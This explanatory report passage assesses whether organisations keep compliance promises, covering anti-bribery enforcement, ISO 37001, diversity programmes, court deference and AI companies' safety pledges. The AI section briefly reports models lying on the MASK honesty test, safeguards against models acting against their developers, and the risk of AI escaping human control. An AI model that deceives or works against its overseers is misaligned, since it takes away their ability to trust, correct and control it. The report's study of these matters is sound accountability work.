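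Christensen, Maffett and Rauter (2020), in *Policeman for the World*, used this change to study the effect of a credible threat. American prosecutors could reach some companies from other OECD countries because those companies had a US stock listing or US operations. The study compared them with similar companies that prosecutors could not easily reach. After enforcement increased, the companies within reach cut capital spending in countries with a high risk of corruption by about 16% more than the others.

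Some companies also took more care over their investments. Buyers subject to the Act spent 34% longer, about 43 days, examining companies they planned to acquire in high-risk countries. Companies already operating in such countries reported fewer weaknesses in their internal controls and had to correct their accounts for clerical errors less often. The controls probably did improve, because the drop in corrections is harder to explain away than the other two findings. A longer investigation could just mean more paperwork, and a company can report fewer weaknesses by looking less hard.

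None of these results is a count of bribes. A company that stays out of a corrupt country pays no bribes there, but a less scrupulous competitor might take its place. Christensen and colleagues found that investors from outside the OECD replaced some of the lost investment, but not all of it. Stricter enforcement may therefore have reduced bribery partly by reducing investment, which hurts people in countries that need it.

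The results are better evidence about the effects of law than of reputation. In Healy and Serafeim's ratings, the strength of enforcement in a company's home country was also one of the best predictors of its score. A company may want a programme for the sake of its reputation, but the chance of prosecution seems to have had a lot to do with how seriously it treated the risk.

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in new enforcement of the Act, and the Justice Department issued narrower guidelines that June. Christensen and colleagues' enforcement records end in 2017, so they can't show how companies responded. If fear of prosecution was the main reason for companies' caution, those under American jurisdiction should now spend less time on these checks and invest more in high-risk countries than companies that other governments might still prosecute. If they keep doing the same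 checks, reputation or managers' own values probably matter more than the earlier results suggest.

### Can stricter compliance defeat its purpose?

In 2014 the researcher Wijen argued that making companies carry out a policy to the letter can undermine its purpose. Inspectors need clear, uniform rules that they can check, but bribery works differently from one place to another and it is hard to tell which practices prevent it. Companies that must follow fixed rules are less free to adapt them to local conditions. Enforcement can therefore reduce policy-practice decoupling, where companies don't carry out their policies, while increasing means-ends decoupling, where they carry them out without achieving the intended result.

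Suppose a company requires the same 60-question form for each of its 500 foreign agents, and inspectors check that every form is complete. The compliance staff spend the year chasing missing answers, and nobody has time to ask why one agent, whose form is perfect, receives three times the normal commission. Inspectors would find full compliance, but a company that left some forms incomplete and investigated only its ten most suspicious agents might prevent more bribery.

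Wijen gives the example of child labour, where strict enforcement of a ban can make poor families poorer if they depend on what their children earn. The danger is real, but Wijen doesn't show how often it occurs, and the companies that faced American enforcement seem to have improved some of their controls. Whether the trade-off appears probably depends on what inspectors ask for.

Schembera, Haack and Scherer (2022), in *From Compliance to Progress*, followed a debate about this problem over several years among people working against corruption in Asia and the West. The usual Western approach was to tolerate no departure from the rules, and the two sides at first had different ideas of what good anti-corruption work was. Through continued discussion, in which they adapted ideas to local conditions and criticised each other's efforts in public, they moved away from strict compliance towards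 judging companies by their progress.

This study examined how people's ideas changed and does not show whether bribery fell. Judging progress may suit local conditions better than a universal checklist, but it also gives companies more room to overstate their success. An outsider can check whether an agent filled in a form, but a claim of progress against bribery is very hard to test when nobody knows how many bribes the company paid to begin with.

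### What does an ISO 37001 certificate show?

Companies can also pay an outside auditor to certify their anti-bribery programme under ISO 37001, a 2016 standard from the organisation behind ISO 14001. *Getting the most out of the ISO 37001 standard*, a study by the anti-corruption research centre U4, reports that accredited auditors had certified 898 organisations by the end of 2019. The standard's supporters hoped that customers would reward certified companies even in countries where the authorities rarely enforced bribery laws.

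A certificate lasts three years, with an audit in each of the two years between full assessments. Auditors read documents, interview staff and visit sites to look for serious failures in the system. If a company trains only half the staff it planned to because it never set aside the money, it can't be certified. If it fell short because the trainer was ill, it can still get its certificate but must fix the problem before the next annual audit.

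Auditors visit only a sample of sites, usually the square root of the total, so a company with 100 offices can expect visits to 10. The standard calls for "reasonable" and "appropriate" measures without giving thresholds, and auditor quality varies between countries. A company may also certify only one department. One interviewee described a bank that could certify its purchasing department, although its lending department was more exposed to corruption, and then advertise the certificate as if it covered the whole bank. An accredited auditor should withdraw a certificate that is advertised this way.

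Some companies want a certificate without an audit. One certifier told U4 that it had refused a large sum from such a company, which announced a few weeks later that an unaccredited auditor had certified it. The certificate is fairly cheap, at €10,000 to €20,000, though the programme behind it can cost much more. For a large company, then, the certificate is a costly signal only if the auditor insists on a working programme.

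Auditors told U4 that attitudes and practices had improved over the three years, even at sites they had not visited before. The auditors have first-hand knowledge, but they earn their living from certification, and U4 had no measure of bribery to compare with their impressions.

Two places in Quebec reached opposite conclusions about the standard. A commission in Montreal advised the city against using it, partly because it gave a false sense of security and did too little to address fraud and collusion. Granby, a town of 70,000, obtained the certificate. In the process, it identified risks such as conflicts of interest among people who held overlapping positions, introduced declarations of interests and publicised a tip line. An interviewee said losing the certificate would now damage the reputation of the town's officials. That gives them a reason to maintain the programme, if they believe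 the auditor would withdraw the certificate.

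## Did diversity programmes change who gets hired and promoted?

Diversity programmes are easier to evaluate than anti-bribery programmes, because American companies with more than 100 employees must tell the government every year how many women and members of racial minorities they employ in each broad type of job. Researchers can therefore compare a workplace before and after it adopted one. These programmes aim to reduce discrimination and raise the share of women and minorities in jobs where there are few of them. People disagree about whether companies should pursue those aims, but the records help show which programmes achieved them.

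*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) combined these reports with a survey of personnel managers. The managers reported which of seven programmes their workplace had ever used, and when each programme started and stopped. The final sample covered 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002, with a median of 25 years of data per workplace.

Three of the programmes made a person or group responsible for progress. One was the affirmative action plan, a yearly review in which an employer compares its workforce with the people available to hire, sets goals and names someone to pursue them. The other two were full-time diversity staff and committees of people from different departments. Two more programmes, training and performance evaluations, were meant to reduce managers' bias. The last two, networking and mentoring, were meant to give women and minorities the contacts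 and advice that white men often got informally.

### Which programmes worked?

The table shows the estimated percentage of managers from each group before and after a typical workplace adopted each programme. Bold marks changes that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Programme | Workplaces using it in 2002 | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | 63% | **13.2 → 14.2** | 1.7 → 1.7 | **2.4 → 2.5** |
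| Diversity committee | 19% | **23.0 → 26.2** | **1.4 → 1.8** | **2.0 → 2.2** |
| Full-time diversity staff | 11% | **15.7 → 17.1** | **1.4 → 1.6** | **2.1 → 2.4** |
| Diversity training for managers | 39% | 19.4 → 19.4 | **1.7 → 1.6** | 2.2 → 2.3 |
| Evaluating managers on diversity | 19% | **16.0 → 16.8** | 1.7 → 1.7 | **2.4 → 2.2** |
| Networking | 19% | **19.3 → 20.6** | 1.4 → 1.4 | **2.0 → 1.8** |
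| Mentoring | 11% | 21.6 → 21.5 | **1.7 → 2.1** | 2.1 → 2.2 |

Committees and full-time staff were the only programmes followed by gains for all three groups, and few workplaces had either. Training was much more common, but afterwards the share of white women didn't change and the share of Black women fell slightly.

Kalev and colleagues got these figures by estimating how each programme changed the odds that a manager belonged to a given group. If p is the group's share of managers, the odds are p / (1 − p). A coefficient of β in their model means that the odds are multiplied by e^β. For the effect of diversity committees on Black women's odds, β was 0.242, which is a 27% increase. Black women held 1.4% of management jobs to begin with, so this increase raised their share to only 1.8%.

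The model compared each workplace with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected all workplaces in a given year, so a company's long-standing support for diversity would not make its programmes look effective. But a new chief executive might set up a committee and also personally press for more women managers, and the model would then attribute the effects of both to the committee. Kalev and colleagues tried to detect such cases by checking for changes two or three years before adoption, and by repeating the analysis using only workplaces that eventually adopted each programme. The results were similar, which makes a hidden common cause less likely but can't exclude one that appeared at the same time as the programme.

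The reports also group all managers above first-line supervisor in one category. The gains could be entirely in junior management, and the study can't show whether any programme helped women or Black employees become executives.

Some theorists expect the first organisations to adopt a practice to be the most committed to it, and later ones to copy it to look respectable. Kalev and colleagues looked separately at the first 15%, 25% and 40% of adopters and found that diversity programmes worked no better for these early adopters. Early adoption is only a rough sign of commitment, but this is some evidence that the kind of programme mattered more than a company's reason for adopting it.

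### Why did it help to put someone in charge?

Kalev and colleagues start their explanation with decoupling. Managers have production quotas and budgets to meet, and if diversity is everyone's responsibility but nobody's main job, they tend to carry on as before. A diversity officer can examine the figures each year, notice that one department never promotes women, and ask its manager why. A committee can do something similar by bringing together people with the power to change hiring in their own departments. For example, a task force at the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche set up groups to analyse the gap between men and women, recommend changes and monitor the results.

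Training doesn't give anyone that job. A manager might learn about stereotypes and then go on choosing whom to promote in the same way. Training can also cause resentment, or draw attention to stereotypes that people then apply. The results for evaluations are harder to explain, because evaluations do hold managers to account. Perhaps diversity was a small part of a long appraisal, and a manager with a poor score had nobody to help find out what was wrong. This is a guess, because the study did not observe how the evaluations were carried out.

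The other programmes worked somewhat better where someone was responsible for diversity, as we would expect if responsibility is what matters. At employers with a plan, committee or diversity staff, the odds that a manager was a Black woman rose 35% after mentoring was introduced. Elsewhere, mentoring made no clear difference for Black women. Each of the other three programmes also did better for one group when someone was responsible, but none matched the committees' gains across all the groups.

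Training had very different results at federal contractors, which had to follow affirmative action rules and usually put someone in charge of compliance. After training, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 11% at contractors and fell by about 9% at other employers. Employers seem to have responded more to being checked than to the rules themselves. Becoming a contractor did not by itself increase the share of any of the three groups in management, but a government compliance review was followed by a rise of about 8% in the odds for both white women and Black men. Discrimination lawsuits were followed by gains for all three groups, including a 15% rise in the odds for white women.

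The effect of the goals in affirmative action plans is less clear. Kalev and colleagues cite a study by Jonathan Leonard of 3,091 contractors, whose hiring goals were far too optimistic and almost never met. Still, contractors that set higher goals made more progress. An outsider who checked only whether employers met their goals would have judged nearly all the plans failures and missed this pattern.

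### What did an hour of training change?

In 2018 police arrested two Black men who were waiting for a friend at a Starbucks in Philadelphia and had not ordered anything. Starbucks responded by announcing it would close all its US stores for an afternoon to give staff bias training, a measure that would be highly visible to customers.

Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019), in *The mixed effects of online diversity training*, tested an online bias course lasting about an hour in a large global company. The company invited 10,983 salaried employees, and 3,016 of them, from 63 countries, agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned them to the bias course or to a similar-looking course on listening and making colleagues feel safe to speak. The bias course explained research on stereotypes, gave employees feedback on a test of their own associations between gender and careers, and let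 them practise responding to situations at work.

At the end of the course, employees who had taken the bias training expressed about 0.15 standard deviations more support for women. They were also more willing to admit that they were as biased as other people, and chose more inclusive responses to imagined situations at work. Employees outside the United States accounted for most of the change in support and in intended behaviour, and American employees had been more supportive to begin with.

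The company then gave employees three opportunities to act, without mentioning the training:

- Three weeks after recruitment for the course ended, it invited them to nominate up to five colleagues for informal mentoring over coffee.
- After six weeks, it asked them to nominate a colleague for an award for excellence.
- After fourteen weeks, it asked whether they would talk to a new employee on the phone, whom the email described as a man or a woman at random.

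None of the three showed a significant overall effect on how employees treated women. On average, trained employees nominated 0.003 more women for mentoring than the others did.

Some groups did change their behaviour. The training led women in the United States to nominate about one extra woman for every five trained, mostly because they sought out senior colleagues. Trained employees from racial minorities there also nominated more minority colleagues for the award, while white employees did not. Chang and colleagues point out that such training doesn't usually aim to change these groups' behaviour. Testing many subgroups will also produce some positive results by chance, so these exceptions are less certain than the weak overall effect.

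This was a favourable test in some ways, since the employees had volunteered and the course drew on earlier research. Chang and colleagues found no backlash and thought this might be because nobody had to attend. Longer or repeated training might do more. But a company that judged this course by the survey at the end would have called it a success, even though employees may have given the answers they thought the company wanted.

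### Can a programme make outsiders less suspicious?

A programme that does little can cause harm beyond its cost if people take it as evidence of fairness and stop looking for discrimination.

In *Presumed Fair*, Kaiser, Major and colleagues (2013) ran a series of experiments on whether diversity programmes make companies seem fairer. In one, 66 white men looked at 40 job applicants, half men and half women, with matching qualifications. The company had shortlisted seven men and three women. Half the participants had read that its managers took a course called "Fostering Women's Success", and the other half had read that the course was called "Fostering Employee Success". Those who had read about the women's course rated the company as fairer to women (5.65 compared with 5.05 on a seven-point scale) and were less inclined to side with women who sued it (2.57 compared with 3.23).

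In another experiment, 39 white male students examined personnel records in which women earned 81% as much as men with equivalent jobs, experience and education. Students who had also seen a diversity statement and read about diversity training were less sure that the company discriminated, rating this at 6.85 out of 10, compared with 8.53 among the other students. They remembered the pay gap just as well, so reading about the programme seems to have changed how they interpreted the evidence.

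A single sentence had a similar effect in a third experiment. White men read a newspaper article about a real sex discrimination case against the drug company Novartis. Those whose article mentioned that *Working Mother* magazine had listed Novartis among the 100 best companies judged the women's case less valid, at 4.22 out of 7 compared with 4.87 for the other men. White adults who read about a Black employee suing a fictional company also liked him less if they had seen the company's diversity statement.

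These samples were small, and the participants had nothing at stake. A diversity statement also had much less effect than the company's record. In the largest experiment, with 245 white adults, a statement raised the fairness rating by 0.30 points, while equal promotion rates raised it by 1.37 points compared with unequal ones. Among participants who saw that the company promoted 28% of its white employees but only 10% of its minority employees, the statement made no statistically significant difference. Kaiser and colleagues therefore give good reason to think that a visible programme can lower suspicion, but people still take a bad record into account.

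Disadvantaged groups can respond this way too. In *It's fair for us*, Brady, Kaiser and colleagues found that women rated a company as fairer to women, and were less supportive of suing it, if it offered diversity training, even when its hiring had disadvantaged women.

A visible programme can therefore make people less likely to recognise discrimination, which lowers its coverage ratio. A weak safeguard can thus reduce the pressure to adopt a better one.

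### Did judges look behind the policies?

Judges have more time than participants in an online experiment, and lawyers on both sides point out what they miss. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) examined 1,024 randomly selected opinions in federal employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They defined judicial deference as treating an employer's policies or procedures as evidence that it had not discriminated, without seriously examining whether they were adequate. Deference became more common over time. It was most likely when the employees suing had little power and when the judge had to decide something nobody could observe, such as an employer's intentions.

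Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, used the same opinions to see who won. In the district courts, where cases begin, judges deferred to at least one policy or procedure in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35% by 1999. Appeal court judges in the sample never deferred before 1980, but did so in almost 30% of opinions by the mid-1990s.

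In one New York case, a woman said that her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's policy required her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do". In another case, an appeal court accepted that an employer had dismissed a Black man as part of a general cut in staff, although it dismissed no one else.

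Each policy or procedure that a judge deferred to without examining it was associated with about two-thirds lower odds that the employee would win anything. Employees won something in 43% of cases, and one instance of deference would correspond to a drop from that average chance to about 20%. The odds were about 70% lower when a judge examined a policy and found it adequate, so an unexamined policy was almost as useful to the employer.

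The association between judges' deference and employers' wins doesn't prove that deference caused the wins. A judge may have decided for the employer first and then cited its policies to support the ruling, or may not have examined a policy because the employee's case was weak for other reasons. Krieger and colleagues answer the first objection by noting that the association was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise ruled for employees more often. It also appeared when employers asked the judge to rule for them without a trial, a stage at which judges are not supposed to draw inferences in the employer's favour. The second objection is harder to answer, because a written opinion may not show how strong the employee's evidence was.

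Like the courts, investors and rating firms may reward companies for what they say about diversity. In *Diversity Washing* (2024), Baker, Larcker and colleagues compared how much listed American companies discussed diversity in their disclosures with the sex and race of their employees. Companies that said much more than their workforces justified got better environmental, social and governance scores, and attracted more money from investors who care about those scores. They were also more likely to be penalised for discrimination. A gap at one moment isn't proof of deception, because a company with few women might talk about diversity a lot when it has just begun trying to hire more. The higher rate of penalties makes that explanation less convincing for the group as a whole.

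### What happened when the pressure reversed?

For decades, American companies could expect the federal government to approve of their diversity programmes. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1965 order that required federal contractors to take affirmative action, and told government agencies to oppose diversity programmes that his administration considered illegal. The Civil Rights Act still banned discrimination, but a visible programme could now get a company into trouble.

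Meta, which owns Facebook, had already announced that month that it was closing its diversity team and would no longer require managers to consider a diverse group of candidates for each job. It cited a changing legal and policy landscape, and said it would still look for candidates from different backgrounds. The retailer Costco kept its programmes. Its board opposed a shareholder proposal for a report on the risks of keeping them, and more than 98% of the votes went against it.

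Meta's explanation suggests that outside pressure strongly influenced how long its programmes lasted. It doesn't show that they were ineffective, because a company may also abandon an effective programme once it becomes a legal risk. Costco's decision doesn't show that its programmes worked, either. Its customers and staff may have wanted to keep them, in which case Costco was also protecting its reputation, but with a different audience.

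Changes in language are an especially poor guide to what companies do. A company can remove the word "diversity" from its annual report, rename its diversity committee and continue to check promotions as before. Another can keep the diversity statement on its website after dismissing the only person who checked its hiring and promotion figures. A count based on language would list only the first company as having retreated.

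Kalev and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of dropping diversity programmes depends heavily on which ones companies drop. If most companies cancel training, the share of women and minorities in management may barely change. The share should fall further where companies abolish committees and diversity staff, or where contractors stop reviewing their workforces because the law no longer requires it. Hiring and promotion figures would show this more reliably than announcements, but slowly, since most managers stay in their jobs for years.

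## Do AI companies keep their public safety promises?

Researchers checking AI companies' safety promises have mostly had to rely on what the companies choose to publish, since they have no equivalent of the government's workforce figures. The first comprehensive check covered eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust that AI companies made to the White House. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House set up no way to check whether they kept the commitments.

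*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no criteria drawn from those commitments, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. The evidence came from documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every criterion separately, agreed 76% of the time, and settled the rest with their co-authors. On average, companies met 53% of the criteria. OpenAI did best, at 83%, and Apple worst, at 13%.

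### Did companies do better on the promises that people can see?

The scores in this table come from the study, but the last column is a rough judgement of how visible each kind of work is.

| Commitment | Average score | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | The marks and the tools that detect them |
| Report on models' abilities, limits and tests | 64% | The reports |
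| Research risks to society, and protect privacy and children | 55% | Published research, but little of the internal work |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% | Who belongs to a forum, but not what members tell each other |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave ("red-teaming") | 35% | Whatever results the company publishes |
| Help with problems such as climate change, and educate the public | 35% | Most projects, since companies like to announce them |
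| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | The scheme, which can't work if nobody knows about it |
| Protect model weights, the files that hold a trained model | 17% or 23% | Very little |

Wang and colleagues give two averages for weight security because they scored Palantir, a data analysis company, inconsistently. In their text, Palantir meets none of the three criteria, which puts 11 companies at zero and the average at 17%. In one of their tables, it meets all three, which raises the average to 23% but still leaves weight security in last place.

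The scores only weakly support the prediction that companies concerned with reputation favour visible safeguards. The four commitments that are easiest to observe (marking AI content, reporting, public projects and rewards for finding flaws) average 56%, and the other four about 41%, but most of that gap comes from marking AI content. Without it, the visible group averages 44%. Half of the companies got full scores for marking because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make them still averaged 84%, helped by an existing industry standard. Rewards for finding flaws fit the prediction less well, because half the companies scored zero on them even though they are public and fairly cheap.

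The individual criteria fit better. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. All 16 belonged to an information-sharing forum, a consortium set up by the US government, but only seven belonged to one that demonstrably shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the government examine their models directly. Describing a model's abilities helps to sell it, and joining a consortium takes little effort. Companies were less likely to take steps that might reveal a problem, although these steps were also harder.

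The low score for security is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang and colleagues counted only public documents. A company with a hundred people guarding its weights would score zero if it had published nothing about them. It might have good reason not to publish, since details of its defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had publicly met each security criterion, so others could probably say more. Some companies also build few models of their own and have little to protect.

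The study therefore can't show that companies neglected security. It also can't show whether they put visible work ahead of hidden work, because it measures only the work they made public. Among the leading developers, the gap was small for OpenAI, which scored 71% on public reporting and 67% on weight security, but large for Google, which scored 86% and 33%.

The study also does not show that signing changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before July 2023. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the next eight. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better.

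### What do the Future of Life Institute's grades add?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes a broader assessment twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on six areas of safety, using 37 indicators. Their evidence, collected up to 3 June 2026, included survey answers from five of the companies. One of the six areas, "existential safety", covers how well a company is preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities and escape human control.

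| Company | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Governance | Current harms | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | B− | C+ | B | B− | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B− | C+ | C+ | C | C | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | B− | C | C+ | C− | C | D | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ | D+ | D− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F | F | C− | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | D− | F | D− | C− | F | D− |
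| xAI | D | D | D− | F | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F | F | F | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | D− | F | F | F | F | F | F |

The three leading companies each got their best grade for information sharing and their worst for existential safety. We would expect this pattern if they put most of their effort into what outsiders can see. But nobody yet knows how to control an AI system much more capable than people, so even a company that spent heavily on the problem in secret might deserve a low grade. The existential safety grade also depends partly on published research, which outsiders can also see.

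The weaker companies' records are harder to explain by visibility alone. A safety framework is easy to write and to show to customers, but DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had not published one, and they also got poor grades for information sharing. Perhaps their customers and governments care less about such documents, in which case reputation would give these companies little reason to produce even the visible safeguards.

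The information-sharing grade also rewards some acts that reveal little. Several of its ten indicators record whether a company signed or returned a document, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or the institute's own survey. Another records whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could be completely open about its models and still disagree with such a ban.

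The institute acknowledges that it can't assess what companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. Their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. They might therefore grade more harshly than sceptics would, although this would affect the overall level of the grades more than the companies' ranking. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that independent scrutiny of open models is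 a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. This is a reasonable objection to some of the grades, but a company that publishes its weights can still test the model for dangerous abilities first and explain what results would stop the release.

### How did companies weaken their promises to pause?

The best-known promise to pause appeared in the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. The policy set the safeguards required at each level of dangerous ability. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build more capable models faster than it could meet those requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, described this commitment as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

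By May 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025) allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic went much further in version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026. It now separates its own plans from the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, and says of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when every close competitor can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. But it has made no promise to wait if it has no clear lead and even one close competitor cannot make that case.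 Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, which was already clear.

Anthropic (2026) explained that danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were inconclusive too, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic added that the American political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company alone might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards.

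Its main argument was that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor also reported this remark.

A company that pauses alone reduces some risks more than others. If five companies offer a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, withdrawing one model changes little, because the attacker can use another. But if the danger is that a company loses control of its own model, every additional company adds another chance of disaster. If each of five companies has an independent 1% chance of causing one, the total risk is 4.9%, and it falls to 3.9% if one company stops. A unilateral pause would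 still have some value, even though the other four might speed up to fill the gap.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for the change. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements as a result. But this is a serious problem for any strict pledge, because a company that has to stop when its own tests show danger has a strong incentive to interpret the tests favourably.

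I think Anthropic's original promise was probably sincere, and not made mainly for its reputation. Anthropic did publicise the pledge when it was easy to keep and drop it when keeping it looked likely to become difficult, as we would expect of a company that had made the pledge for show. But it could have protected its image better by keeping the promise and quietly setting easy requirements for the next level. It says it considered this and rejected it as against the spirit of the policy. The old version of the policy also had some practical effect. Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous requests in order to comply, and it activated stricter safeguards in May 2025. The new version requires a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Still, outsiders who relied on the original promise were worse off when Anthropic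 withdrew it.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, barred further development of any model that still posed a critical risk after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's later change, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

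The Future of Life Institute's experts found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the promises to pause that it made in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated from its own. The evidence on these two companies is a panel's judgement, which is less reliable than comparing successive versions of a policy. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

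Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause, and the chief executive of Google DeepMind has said he would support one. But according to the institute, each company would stop only if several well-resourced companies in different countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. A company gives up little by endorsing such a pause while the others show no sign of agreeing to it.

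OpenAI soon faced the kind of situation for which companies had written these policies. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached that level. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections.

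The interruption to training is some evidence that OpenAI took its rules seriously, since a framework it ignored in practice would not have caused one. But OpenAI was rewriting the rules while deciding how to apply them, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether it kept its original promise.

### How much do companies spend on safety?

The resources a company gives to safety work are a more direct measure of its effort than a policy, and OpenAI once made an unusually specific promise about them. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing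 power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20%.

These accounts suggest that OpenAI did not keep the promise. However, OpenAI had not said how it would spread the 20% over the four years, so outsiders couldn't work out how much the team should have received by the time it closed. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and excluded anything acquired later. If OpenAI's total had grown tenfold, the team's full allocation would have been 2% of the new total.

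In August 2026, OpenAI said it was increasing the computing power it devotes to understanding how its systems reason and act. Axios reported no figure for the increase. Outsiders can't tell whether safety is getting a larger share without knowing the earlier amount and the company's total computing power. For example, if a company doubled its safety computing but tripled its total, safety's share would fall by a third.

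A useful disclosure would state how much computing power and how many staff a company devoted to safety each year, using the same definition of safety work every time. A consistent definition matters because much safety work also improves the product. An engineer who stops a model from inventing facts makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company could increase its reported safety staff by starting to count such people. Even honestly reported figures would measure effort rather than how well the public was protected, but they would show whether a company was putting more resources into safety as its models became more capable.

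### Did companies follow the rules in their frameworks?

The Midas Project, a watchdog group for which Gallagher writes, compares companies' releases with their published frameworks. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that a loss of control may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. Because the limit was a number, outsiders could see immediately that the model exceeded it, and xAI had to defend an exception it had not announced.

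Google made a vaguer promise, to run new safety evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a new version of Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult reasoning, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations covered the release, and later said it had run additional ones. A week after the Deep Think release, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, but Google does not seem to have confirmed this. Google may have done all the testing it promised, but the public could not check during that week.

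Companies sometimes report their own failures. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that others had omitted some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour because outsiders could not easily have discovered the missing techniques, but a company that reviews its own work can also choose which failures to describe as minor.

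### Did OpenAI break its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex?

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its most advanced coding model at the time and the first it had classified as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to protect people if the model itself acts against its developers' intentions, unlike the filters that stop a criminal from using it to attack a bank.

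Gallagher's evidence comes from OpenAI's safety report. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that the measures it had taken might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require safeguards against misalignment only when a model had both High capability in cybersecurity and long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue long tasks without supervision. It also said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. Two critics of the release, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

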